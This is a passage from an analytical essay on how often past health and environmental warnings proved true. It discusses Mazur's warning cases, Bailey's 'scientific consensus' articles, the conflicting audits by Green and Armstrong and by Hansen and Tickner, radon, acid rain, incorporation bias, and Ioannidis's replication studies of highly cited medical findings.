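Warnings were also more often true when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of other health scares. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book against DDT and other pesticides, scores poorly on both of Mazur's hallmarks. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published the book, points out that Carson wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers also remembered thalidomide and a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries. Yet Carson was right that DDT harmed wildlife,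 and anyone who had used the two hallmarks to screen warnings would probably have ignored her.

Mazur could at least compare true warnings with false ones, which is impossible with a list of only vindicated warners. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blogger reviewing a book about ignored warnings, applied the book's scoring system to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and found that they rated as a low priority. The blogger expected the book's authors to dispute the scoring.

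### Publicity

Mazur compared warnings that sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicise with warnings that got routine coverage, and found both kinds equally likely to be valid. True and false warnings were therefore equally likely to get the extra publicity, so the likelihood ratio for heavy publicity is about 1. Hearing a great deal about an alleged hazard gives people no more reason to believe in it than reading one ordinary report.

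With only 31 cases, the estimate is rough. If about half of the true warnings and half of the false ones got heavy publicity, the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio would run from about 0.5 to 2. Heavy publicity could then be weak evidence for or against a warning, but a ratio of 10 would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

The history of fluoridation suggests one reason for the result. According to Mazur, opposition and news coverage rose whenever Americans were worried about a larger issue that fluoridation could symbolise. They peaked in the early 1950s and in 1964, when many feared communism and socialised medicine, and again around 1970, when the new environmental movement was worried about trace poisons. None of these peaks required new evidence about fluoride.

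How respectable a campaign seemed also had little to do with its argument. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, compares the campaign against fluoridation with the campaign against fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Both objected that the authorities were exposing whole populations to low doses of something very dangerous at high doses. Both accused government and industry of ignoring the evidence and worried most about cancer. But the fallout campaign came from the political left and attracted prominent people in Chicago and the big coastal cities, while commentators dismissed the mostly conservative opponents of fluoride as cranks. Mazur suspects the opponents of fluoride were simply further from the country's intellectual centres.

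All of this concerns extra publicity for warnings that had already become public controversies. Mazur's sample can't give a likelihood ratio for becoming a controversy, because all 31 warnings became one. That ratio depends on how many true and false warnings the public never heard about. If there were 100 unheard true warnings and 1,000 unheard false ones, then 18 of 118 true warnings became controversies (15%), along with 13 of 1,013 false ones (1.3%), and the ratio is about 12. If there were instead 1,000 unheard true warnings and 100 unheard false ones, the ratio is 0.15, and a public controversy would be evidence against a warning. Mazur's 31 cases fit both assumptions equally well. A review of Mazur's book in the journal *Choice* noted that nobody had done a comparable study of unheeded warnings that later proved true.

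From 1925, Harrison Martland published studies of young women in New Jersey who had painted watch dials with radium and shaped their brushes with their tongues. He concluded that ten micrograms of radium in the skeleton could kill. The dial-painting industry changed its methods, but as Mazur recounts, few people applied the lesson about tiny doses of radiation elsewhere, and doctors kept using X-rays for complaints as minor as acne. In 1944 doctors used X-rays to shrink Mazur's infected tonsils, a treatment that researchers later found to cause thyroid cancer.

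### What newspapers called a scientific consensus

Ronald Bailey chose his sample for *Scientific Consensus Redux* (Reason, 2010) by searching a newspaper archive instead of using an old list. He was responding to a study in which 97–98% of the most active climate researchers accepted that humans are changing the climate, and he wondered how earlier claims of consensus had fared. He searched Nexis for the phrase "scientific consensus" in major publications before June 1985, a cut-off he calls arbitrary, and found 36 articles.

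Bailey discusses eight subjects from these articles. The table lists seven of them, with his verdicts and a short assessment of each. It omits a medical association's statement that there was no scientific consensus on whether life begins at conception, because there is nothing in it to check.

| Claim and date of report | Bailey's verdict | Assessment now |
|---|---|---|
| Saccharin causes cancer (1979) | Wrong or exaggerated | No good evidence that it does so in people |
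| Dietary fibre reduces colon cancer (1979) | Wrong or exaggerated | Disputed; there may be a modest benefit |
| Fusion could break even within five years (1979) | Wrong or exaggerated | Wrong |
| Carbon dioxide is warming the atmosphere (1981) | Not listed as an error | Right |
| Refrigerant gases (CFCs) deplete the ozone layer (1982) | Wrong or exaggerated | Right |
| High-dose animal tests can identify suspected human carcinogens (1984) | Arguably wrong | Regulators still use them; some researchers object |
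| Acid rain is destroying lakes and forests (1985) | Arguably exaggerated | Disputed |

The fusion forecast is easy to score because it had a deadline. No reactor had produced more energy than it consumed by the end of 1984, so the forecast was wrong regardless of later results. The best-known success came 38 years after the deadline, in December 2022, when the US National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory rather than a power reactor, got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in.

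Bailey scored a narrower claim about fibre than the Washington Post had made. The newspaper reported that the consensus on the causes of cancer had shifted from viruses towards diet, and gave fibre as one of the more important findings. Bailey cites a study of nearly 90,000 women that found no significant link between fibre and colorectal adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a 2005 study that found no reduction in colorectal cancer itself. But when Aune and colleagues pooled 25 studies in the *BMJ* in 2011, they found that the risk of colorectal cancer was about 10% lower for every additional 10 grams of fibre a day. None of these studies tests the broader claim that diet matters more than viruses.

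Ozone is the strangest entry among Bailey's errors. The only article he found reported that the National Research Council had halved its estimate of eventual ozone loss, to 5–9% of the world's ozone if production of two CFCs continued at the 1977 rate. A few years later, newspapers reported the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, so if the 1982 report was wrong, it was too reassuring. Governments then agreed to cut production, so nobody could test the forecast. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and rated ozone loss a real risk, along with global warming and acid rain.

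Bailey lists six of the seven as wrong, exaggerated or arguably so. A more cautious scorer would count saccharin and fusion as failures, greenhouse warming and ozone as successes, and the other three as disputed, which gives between two and five failures out of seven. The cases also overlap, because saccharin is a well-known example of an animal test that misled regulators about the risk to people.

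The search rule also affects the result. Journalists use the phrase "scientific consensus" when somebody disputes a claim, often because a policy depends on it, and rarely for undisputed claims such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bailey's sample therefore probably has more errors than accepted science as a whole. Some of the reports may also have overstated how far scientists agreed. On acid rain, for example, Bailey quotes an environmental lawyer, cited in the New York Times, who said there was a broad consensus.

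In Overcoming Bias' *Beware "Consensus"?*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that when the media go out of their way to say that a scientific consensus opposes a contrarian view, the contrarian may be right. Testing this would require a second sample of claims that scientists accepted just as widely but that journalists didn't describe in this way. If those claims failed as often, the media's emphasis on consensus wouldn't be evidence for the contrarian view. Hanson did say that contrarians should make getting better studies of this kind a high priority.

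Anyone repeating Bailey's search today would need to count differently. He found 457 articles from the year before his own appeared that used the phrase, and 342 of them also mentioned climate change. A sample from that year would be mostly about one claim, so the verdict on that claim would determine the overall score.

### Saccharin

Saccharin is a useful case because the official verdict on it changed twice. After researchers found that the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, the US government decided in 1977 to require a warning on products containing it. In July 1979 the Washington Post reported a broad consensus that saccharin causes cancer. Two years later the federal National Toxicology Program listed it as reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in people.

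In 1997 the programme's scientific advisers voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the list, as Oncology News International's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an 'Anticipated' Carcinogen* reported. In 1999 the International Agency for Research on Cancer moved it to the category for substances whose ability to cause cancer in humans can't be classified. According to OEHHA, California's environmental health agency, this was because the tumours depend on features of rat urine that human urine doesn't share.

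The National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens in 2000. In the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*, Kenneth Olden, the director of the institute that issued the list, said that people had used saccharin for decades without any increase in cancer rates. President Clinton signed a law ending the warning labels later that year. The Environmental Protection Agency kept saccharin on its list of hazardous wastes for another decade, until a petition from makers of low-calorie foods succeeded, according to KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010).

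A historian would have scored the saccharin warning as true in 1985 and false in 2001. Mazur chose cases that were a generation old partly because opinion on many of them had changed since Lawless wrote. But a generation may not be enough, since saccharin took 23 years to go from the warning label to the delisting. A sample of recent alarms would contain many cases at the stage saccharin had reached in 1985.

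Some people still reject the later verdict. *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* gives the objections of Michael Jacobson, director of the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, who cited animal studies that found cancers in other organs. The group also rates saccharin "Avoid" and argues that it could cause cancer in people by some mechanism other than the one in rats. The international agency's category doesn't rule this out, because "not classifiable" describes the evidence and isn't a finding of safety.

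Even so, Hansen and Tickner accept saccharin as one of only four genuine cases of needless regulation among their 88. Their standard requires at least 67% confidence that the supposed risk did not exist. They also defend the officials of 1977, who could not have known that the rat tumours were irrelevant to people. Olden likewise called the original listing prudent. People who act on a false alarm are not necessarily careless, so a count of false alarms is a poor measure of how well experts judged the evidence they had.

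### A hundred and one promising discoveries

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* had the clearest sampling rule of the three studies. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) selected every article in six leading journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or a new way of preventing disease, which gave them 101 articles. They then checked what had become of each promise by October 2002.

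| Stage reached by October 2002 | Number of the 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

A list of medical breakthroughs would have left out the 74 discoveries that never reached a published randomised trial. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues also found that a discovery without a published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later, so their follow-up of about twenty years should have caught most of the eventual trials, though perhaps not all the licences. Hindsight could still have influenced the sample, because the researchers could have known which treatments had succeeded when they decided which articles had made a clear promise.

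The 5% shows how seldom a claim accepted by the editors of leading journals goes on to win acceptance from the regulators and doctors who decide on treatments. It is not the share of fringe ideas that turn out to be true, because these discoveries were promising, which is almost the opposite of fringe. According to Ioannidis in *Materializing research promises*, the six journals included *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, so editors and referees had already selected the work from a much larger number of submissions.

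A discovery can also be correct but never reach clinical use, because the drug it leads to is too toxic or too expensive, or because no company wants to make it. Even if every promise with a favourable trial was true, and the 8 that had only unfavourable trials were false, the truth of the other 74 would be unknown, so the share of true promises could be anything from 19% to 92%.

Even some of the 19 may be false. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, gives an example of a small trial with a 20% chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 5% chance of a positive result for one that doesn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 20/5, or 4. If one treatment works for every ten that don't, the odds rise from 1:10 to 4:10, so a treatment that passes the trial has less than a 30% chance of working.

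Discoveries moved into human trials about eight times as fast when one of the original authors worked in industry (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis prefers the explanation that companies mostly developed research they had joined at the very beginning and seldom took up other work, in which case many true discoveries may have gone untested for lack of a sponsor. Companies may instead have been good at spotting the discoveries that would work. Ioannidis also suspects that many of the promises were premature, because biologists of the time studied one or a few pathways in diseases that involve hundreds of genes.

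A stroke-drug study by O'Collins and colleagues, which Ioannidis describes, comes closer to measuring how well researchers choose which treatments to test in people. They collected 1,026 treatments that scientists had tried on animals with strokes, and compared those that went on to human testing with those that didn't. The two groups had reduced brain damage in the animals by similar amounts. Researchers do not seem to have picked the treatments that worked best in animals, though they may have had other good reasons for their choices, such as safety.

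## The same warnings, opposite verdicts

However researchers sample past warnings, someone still has to decide which were true. Two teams have audited past health and environmental alarms, including several of the same cases, and their results look like opposites. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, judged 26 well-known alarms and concluded that none of the forecasts was accurate. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, including saccharin, and confirmed only four as false.

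### How each team chose and judged its cases

Green and Armstrong wanted to predict what would become of the alarm over man-made climate change. They used a method they call structured analogies, which means asking experts for similar past situations, scoring how each turned out, and predicting that the new situation will go the same way. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) reports that they received 71 suggestions and kept 26. To qualify, an alarm had to rest on forecasts of human catastrophe from people's effects on the physical environment. Experts, politicians and the media had to have endorsed it, and it had to come with calls for strong action. The outcome also had to be known, according to instructions the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*.

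The 26 alarms run from Thomas Malthus's 1798 forecast of famine to a 2008 scare about mobile-phone towers. *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon 2011), testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, explains the scoring. Green and Armstrong separately gave each forecast −1 if it was wrong about the direction of the effect, 0 if there was little or no effect, and +1 if it was accurate. No alarm got +1. Governments had acted on 23 of the 26, and Green and Armstrong judged the action harmful in 20 cases and effective in none. The testimony describes these results as preliminary and likely to change once other people contributed scores. *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong 2014) gave the same totals.

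Hansen and Tickner searched for cases that someone had already described as a false alarm or as overregulation, and most of their 88 came from four works critical of regulation. They confirmed a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the supposed harm did not exist. They looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at reviews by national agencies, and then at journal articles. They usually declined to call a risk a false alarm if scientific bodies disagreed about it.

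| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Air pollution in the United States |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

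At least four of the 88 warnings were therefore false. The 11 cases in which regulators never acted include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which several large studies contradicted. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so there was no mistaken regulation to count. The 11 also include a true warning about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. If all 11 of these warnings and all 32 undecided ones were false, the total would be 47 of 88. Even if we accept all of Hansen and Tickner's classifications, we can conclude only that between 5% and 53% of the warnings were false.

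The two teams put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Hansen and Tickner treat a warning as possibly true until strong evidence shows there was no harm. Armstrong and colleagues want scientific proof that a policy will improve matters before a government adopts it, and Green and Armstrong count an alarm as wrong if the harm remains unconfirmed. For example, Hansen and Tickner call the evidence on mad cow disease inconclusive, while Green and Armstrong say that any link between the cattle disease and the human brain disease is unconfirmed, and count that alarm as wrong.

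In both audits, the treatment of doubtful cases suited the team's views on regulation. Armstrong and colleagues asked Congress to stop funding climate research and to repeal regulations that assume global warming. By their own account, they had concluded that the climate alarm was an "anti-scientific political movement" before they began collecting analogies. Hansen and Tickner wrote for a European Environment Agency series whose first volume covered early warnings that governments had ignored. They argue that officials worry too much about false alarms and too little about missing real dangers. A team with strong views can still judge cases correctly, but those views are a reason to check the verdicts that helped its argument.

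Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made that check on the original journal version of the 88-case audit, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). Cox objected that they called highly uncertain risks "real" for poor reasons, such as treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. Criteria like these can lead to a harmless substance being counted as a real risk, which might be why the team found so few false alarms. The 2013 list still classes the flavouring MSG as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

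Green and Armstrong's list has mistakes in the other direction. They say there is no scientific evidence that lead from vehicle exhaust was harmful in practice. Health agencies now agree that lead damages children's brains even at low doses, and petrol was a major source of it.

### Ten alarms on both lists

At least ten alarms appear on both lists, though the two teams don't always define them in the same way.

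| Alarm | Green and Armstrong's case against it | Hansen and Tickner's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Little environmental damage and no harm to people | Real risk |
| Asbestos | Harmed some workers, but not the public as forecast | Real risk (in schools) |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Poorly understood; the sea is a far larger source of chlorine | Real risk |
| DDT | Research did not support the forecast of cancer | Real risk |
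| Mercury in fish | Official "safe" levels are unreasonably low | Real risk |
| Passive smoking | Proper studies did not support serious harm | Real risk (lung cancer) |
| Radon in homes | Any effect is small or non-existent | Real risk |
| Mad cow disease | Few deaths, and no confirmed link to beef | Undecided |
| Electrical wiring | Thousands of studies established no link to illness | Undecided |
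| Fluoridated water | No support for ill effects at the usual dose | Regulators never acted |

Some of these pairs of verdicts are compatible. On fluoride, both teams treat the health warning as unproven at best, but Hansen and Tickner can't call it a regulatory false alarm because regulators never acted on it. On asbestos, Green and Armstrong accept that people who worked with some kinds for long periods got lung cancer more often, but they score the much larger claim that tiny exposures would cause millions of extra deaths in the general population. On DDT, Green and Armstrong score the forecast that it would cause cancer in people, while Hansen and Tickner respond to critics who blame restrictions on DDT for malaria deaths.

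The teams disagree about the facts behind other warnings. The US government warned that hundreds of thousands of babies a year were at risk from mercury in the fish their mothers ate. In The Gazette, Green replies that 74% of Japanese women of childbearing age exceed the American "at risk" level, and that there is no evidence that Japanese people are mentally deficient. This is a reasonable argument against a forecast of widespread brain damage, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because a loss of two or three IQ points would not show up in a casual comparison of whole countries.

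The disputed verdicts explain only part of the difference between the two results. If Green and Armstrong counted the table's seven "real risks" as accurate warnings, their share of wrong forecasts would fall from 100% to 73%. If Hansen and Tickner counted all seven as false alarms, their number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 11 of 88, or 12.5%. Most of the remaining gap comes from how the teams chose cases and what they counted as false.

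The two figures also measure different things. Green and Armstrong's is the share of prominent, costly environmental alarms that came true as forecast, while Hansen and Tickner's is the share of alleged false alarms that meet a strict definition of the term. Both could be right, because a warning can fall short of its forecast and still be about a real danger.

Neither figure is a base rate for warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner's method excludes undisputed successes, such as the warning about thalidomide, because no critic calls them false alarms. Green and Armstrong's method excludes routine warnings that officials deal with cheaply, such as those that lead to a recall of contaminated food, because nobody has to demand strong action. The audits can't provide likelihood ratios either, since Green and Armstrong left out warnings that had not won acceptance.

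Hansen and Tickner rate the climate warning a real risk. Green and Armstrong forecast that global temperature would have no trend this century and would stay within 0.5°C of its 2013 average. They suggested checking this against a satellite record kept at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Spencer reports in *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* that this record has a warming trend of 0.16°C a decade from 1979 to May 2026. At that rate, temperatures would leave the half-degree margin after about thirty years. The trend is also only about half of the 0.3°C a decade that Green and Armstrong attribute to the UN's climate panel.

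### Radon

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and collects in buildings. It caused lung cancer in uranium miners, and in the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that it was also killing people in their homes. Green and Armstrong say the agency forecast up to 30,000 deaths a year, and they scored the forecast −1.

Gelman, who had worked on a large study of home radon in the 1990s, pointed out that this score, −1 on Green and Armstrong's scale, means the forecast got the direction wrong, so home radon would have to save lives. Gelman calls that a minority view. Green and Armstrong also gave −1 to the alarm about electrical wiring and cancer, which Gelman thinks should be 0 because most experts believe wiring has no effect on cancer.

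Gelman also doubted that the radon policy was clearly harmful. The agency recommended that people test their homes and fix those with high readings, which costs money and saves some lives. A commenter on Gelman's post scored the forecast as accurate and the effect of the policy as uncertain. Another objection was that radon is a poor analogy for climate change because it could kill only a limited number of people. Radon also comes from the ground, so it doesn't seem to meet Green and Armstrong's own condition that the danger arise from human activity.

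Until the late 1990s, someone could reasonably have called the warning about residential radon unsettled. In *Risk of lung cancer associated with residential radon exposure in south-west England*, Darby, Whitley and colleagues (1998) noted that the usual estimate, that radon in homes caused about one in 20 lung cancers in Britain, came from studies of miners and depended on several assumptions. To get more direct evidence, they interviewed 982 people with lung cancer and 3,185 without it, and measured radon at the addresses where these people had lived over a 30-year period.

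Most studies of this kind were too small to settle the matter alone, so researchers pooled them. *Radiation and cancer risk* gives the pooled results from 2005. Across 13 European studies with 7,148 patients, the risk of lung cancer rose by 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%) for each additional 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air. Across seven North American studies with 3,662 patients, it rose by 11% (0% to 28%). A later analysis of 28 studies also found an 11% rise, with a narrower interval of 5% to 17%, according to the *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*. Green and Armstrong published their scores six years after the 2005 results.

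*Mechanistic Effects of Environmental and Medical Low-Dose Radiation Exposure of the Lung* reports that researchers still argue about whether results from heavily exposed miners apply to ordinary houses. A recent German comparison, *Residential radon exposure and lung cancer histology and stage*, found no significant difference in lung cancer between areas with high and low radon. But the comparison was adjusted only for age and sex, not for smoking, which affects lung cancer far more than radon does. It estimated a 5% higher rate in the high-radon area, with an interval from 8% lower to 20% higher, which is compatible with the pooled results.

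The warning was probably right that radon is dangerous but too high in its forecast of deaths. According to *Radon Exposure*, radon causes an estimated 3% to 14% of lung cancers, depending on the country. About 125,000 Americans die of lung cancer each year, so that range would mean roughly 4,000 to 17,500 deaths, compared with a forecast of up to 30,000. A judge could fairly score the warning as true or as exaggerated, but this evidence doesn't support a score of −1.

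### Acid rain

Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning fuel can turn into acids in the air and fall as acid rain. In the 1980s the US Congress paid for ten years of research on it through the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, which both audits rely on. Green and Armstrong say the programme found little environmental damage and no harm to people, so they score the alarm as wrong. Hansen and Tickner use the programme's 1996 report to show that acid rain was a real risk.

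The 1996 report partly supports each side. It reported no known harm to most forests, but acid rain had damaged certain highly sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir forests in the high mountains of the eastern United States. The report also warned that the damage might spread to more forests if pollution did not fall.

Hansen and Tickner consider damage to some sensitive forests enough to make the risk real. The 1985 newspaper report that Ronald Bailey found carried a much broader warning that acid rain was destroying lakes and forests. Someone who scores that warning on forests alone could say that it greatly overstated the danger and was therefore a false alarm, even though some trees were damaged.

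In 1990 Congress ordered large cuts in the pollution. The first took effect in 1995, and sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations have since fallen by more than 90%. Most of the programme's research came before these cuts, after decades of heavy pollution, so the cuts can't be the main reason most forests looked healthy at the time. But they make it impossible to check the warning that the damage would spread without them.

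### Warnings that prevent the harm

Many warnings are conditional in this way. They describe what will happen if nobody acts, and they are meant to prompt action. If a government acts and the harm never appears, either the danger was never real or the action worked. An auditor who checks only whether the harm occurred can't tell which.

Successful prevention can badly distort a count of false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 100 warnings, 50 are true. Governments act on 40 of the true warnings and 20 of the false ones, and they prevent the harm in 30 of the 40 true cases.

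| | Harm appears | No harm appears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and governments act | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| True, and governments do not act | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| False, and governments act | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| False, and governments do not act | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An auditor who counts a warning as true only if harm appears will call 80 of the warnings false, when only 50 are. The error rate is higher among the 60 warnings that governments acted on. No harm appears in 50 of those cases, so the auditor will call 83% of them false, although only 20 (33%) are. If governments became better at preventing harm, the people who warned them would seem wrong even more often.

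Green and Armstrong's low opinion of the government policies is not independent evidence that the warnings were false. They might argue that government action did no good in any of their 23 cases, so it can't have prevented anything. But someone who has decided that a danger was imaginary will naturally also decide that the action against it achieved nothing.

Their own summary of the 1934 alarm about soil erosion suggests that prevention may have played a part. They say that erosion in Australia declined as land management improved, and that erosion on American cropland has been slowing. Congress created the Soil Conservation Service in 1935, during the Dust Bowl, to teach farmers better methods. Farmers may have lost less soil partly because they and the government took the warning seriously.

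Anyone who raised a false alarm can abuse the excuse by claiming that the response prevented the harm. The best check is to see whether people the response didn't protect were harmed.

The American swine flu alarm of 1976 fails this check. A new flu strain resembling the 1918 pandemic virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease among recipients. That winter the strain did not reappear anywhere in the world. American vaccinations can't explain its absence from other countries, so Hansen and Tickner had good grounds for calling this a false alarm.

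Mad cow disease allows a similar check. By Green and Armstrong's account, Britain slaughtered 8 million cattle after forecasts that the human form of the disease would kill 10 million people by 2010, but suspected deaths never exceeded 28 a year. Millions of people had already eaten British beef for years, so the slaughter came too late to protect them. If the disease passed easily from beef to people, many more of them would have died. The slaughter and the rules about which parts of a cow people could eat may have prevented some later deaths, but they can't account for the gap between forecast and outcome.

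### When acceptance affects the verdict

The invented population of 1,000 fringe ideas can show how much wrong verdicts matter. Experts accepted 10 of the 20 true ideas and 49 of the 980 false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. So far, the historian studying these ideas has known which were true. A real historian depends on judges, who may be influenced by whether experts accepted an idea.

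Suppose the judges call 30% of the accepted false ideas true (14.7 of the 49, on average) because textbooks still repeat them. Suppose also that they call 60% of the unaccepted true ideas false (6 of the 10) because nobody looked into them properly, and that they get everything else right.

| | Judged true | Judged false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 24.7 | 34.3 | 59 |
| Not accepted | 4 | 937 | 941 |
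| Total | 28.7 | 971.3 | 1,000 |

Experts now seem to have accepted 24.7 of 28.7 true ideas (86%) and 34.3 of 971.3 false ones (3.5%). Dividing the unrounded shares gives an apparent likelihood ratio of about 24 instead of 10. The share of accepted ideas that seem to be true rises from 17% to 42%. The experts look better at recognising true ideas only because the judges partly used the experts' acceptance to decide what was true.

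Either kind of error alone would inflate the ratio. It would be about 20 if the judges' only error were calling too many accepted ideas true, and about 14 if their only error were overlooking true ideas that experts had rejected.

Judges who distrust the experts make the opposite mistake. If they called 60% of the accepted true ideas false and got everything else right, the apparent ratio would fall to about 5. If they called every accepted idea false, as Green and Armstrong did with their 26 alarms, the ratio would be zero.

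Judges can also make mistakes unrelated to acceptance. If they get 5% of all verdicts wrong at random, they will call 49 false ideas true, more than twice the number of ideas that are actually true. Experts had accepted few of these 49, so the experts seem to have missed many true ideas, and the apparent ratio falls to about 3.5. Random errors like these usually make a real relationship look weaker.

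Radon researchers have corrected for this kind of error. Nobody can measure exactly how much radon a person breathed over 30 years, and random errors in the measurements make radon look less dangerous than it is. In the pooled European studies, the estimated risk rose by 8% for each additional 100 becquerels using the radon levels as measured, and by 16% after the researchers allowed for the measurement errors. *Effects of spatial variation in dose delivery* gives the 16% figure.

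Hansen and Tickner's verdicts, like Mazur's, may be biased towards accepted ideas. Hansen and Tickner relied on reviews by official bodies, and those bodies, or people who trust them, had often already endorsed the warning.

### Corrections from medical testing

Medical researchers have the same problem, which they call incorporation bias, when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They compare the test's results with a reference standard, which is the best available way to find out who is ill. If doctors use the test's result to decide who is ill, the test will agree with their diagnoses and seem more accurate than it is.

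Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, a talk from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, compares a risk assessment to a diagnostic test. A dangerous substance is like a sick patient, and restricting a harmless substance is a false positive. In Greiner's example, the assessment catches 99% of real risks and clears 80% of harmless substances. At least 80% of the substances assessed must then be dangerous to keep the share of mistaken decisions to regulate below about 5%. By the same formula, if only 10% are dangerous, about 65% of decisions to regulate will be mistaken. Greiner repeats Cox's objection that Hansen and colleagues may have missed many false positives, and suggests measuring the rate by checking old decisions against better evidence.

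The simplest protection against incorporation bias is to keep the test result from the person who makes the diagnosis. A pathologist can examine a tissue sample without knowing what the blood test showed. Someone auditing old ideas could similarly give judges the evidence for and against each idea without telling them whether experts accepted it. This might work for an obscure chemical hazard, but any judge would recognise continental drift. Having two judges doesn't solve the problem if they share a point of view. Green and Armstrong scored their alarms separately, but they had already criticised climate forecasts together.

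Medical researchers also have to find the sick people whom a test misses. Doctors rarely biopsy someone who tested negative, so the missed patients tend to be counted as healthy. One remedy is to biopsy a random sample of people who tested negative and scale up the findings. For fringe ideas, this would mean properly investigating a random sample of rejected ones, which would be expensive. Of the 941 unaccepted ideas in the invented population, 10 are true, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one true idea on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

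If researchers know how often the reference standard is wrong, they can correct for it with algebra. In the invented population, the judges called 24.7 of the 59 accepted ideas true. Suppose a careful re-examination shows that they recognise every accepted idea that is true, but also call 30% of the accepted false ones true. If *t* is the real number of true ideas among the 59, then:

***t* + 0.3 × (59 − *t*) = 24.7**

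The judges called 4 of the unaccepted ideas true. If they recognise only 40% of true ideas and never call a false one true, the real number of true unaccepted ideas is *t* = 4/0.4 = 10. With 10 accepted and 10 unaccepted true ideas, the likelihood ratio is again 10.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the error rates. If the historian believed the judges wrongly approved 20% of the accepted false ideas instead of 30%, the equation would give about 16 true ideas among the 59, and the corrected ratio would be 14. The historian also needs separate error rates for accepted and unaccepted ideas, because the bias is the difference between them.

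When medical statisticians have no reliable standard to check against, they can estimate the error rates of several imperfect tests from how often the tests agree. The simplest versions of this method assume that the tests' errors are independent. Greiner makes a related point about staged risk assessments, where an error at one stage can make an error at the next more likely. Auditors of old warnings often read the same official reviews or the same critical books. If a review is wrong, they will all make the same mistake, and the method will count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

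## Studies that test accepted findings directly

The auditors of past warnings often took their verdicts from official bodies that had already endorsed the warnings. In a replication study, researchers get the verdict from new data by repeating a published study as closely as they can and checking whether the same result appears. If they also have a separate record of how other scientists received the original finding, they can measure a likelihood ratio instead of guessing it.

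Researchers have used citation counts to gauge how much attention a finding attracted, and forecasts made before a replication to gauge how strongly other scientists believed it.

### Highly cited medical studies

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined all 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures that leading medical journals had published between 1990 and 2003 and that had more than 1,000 citations. For comparison, he matched each one with a less cited study of similar design from the same journal and year. These comparison studies were also widely cited, with a median of 157 citations. He then looked for other research on the same question that was of comparable size or better controlled.

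| What the other research found | Highly cited | Less cited |
|---|---|---|
| A similar benefit | 20 | 20 |
| A much smaller or more limited benefit | 7 | 8 |
| No benefit | 7 | 2 |
| No adequate research to compare | 11 | 8 |
| Original study had reported no benefit | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 49 | 49 |

Among the studies that reported a benefit and that somebody had properly checked, 20 of the 34 highly cited ones held up (59%), as did 20 of the 30 less cited ones (67%). Ioannidis chose the studies by their citations, so the counts give an odds ratio:

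**(20/14) ÷ (20/10) = 0.71**

Only 115 articles of any kind in these journals had reached 1,000 citations, and when acceptance is that rare, the odds ratio is close to the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 0.71 would make fame slight evidence against a finding, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 2.0, so fame could also be uninformative or slightly favourable. In an analysis that accounts for the matching, Ioannidis estimated that the odds of a contradicted or weakened result were 1.6 times as high for the famous studies (0.6 to 4.0). Inverted to match the ratio above, that is about 0.6.

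A study's method was a better guide than its fame to whether its findings would hold up. Among the highly cited studies, later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 that had not assigned treatments at random, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. In one of the five, a study of American nurses, women who took hormones after the menopause had 44% fewer coronary events. A randomised trial of 16,608 women later found that the hormones raised the risk of these events by 29%.

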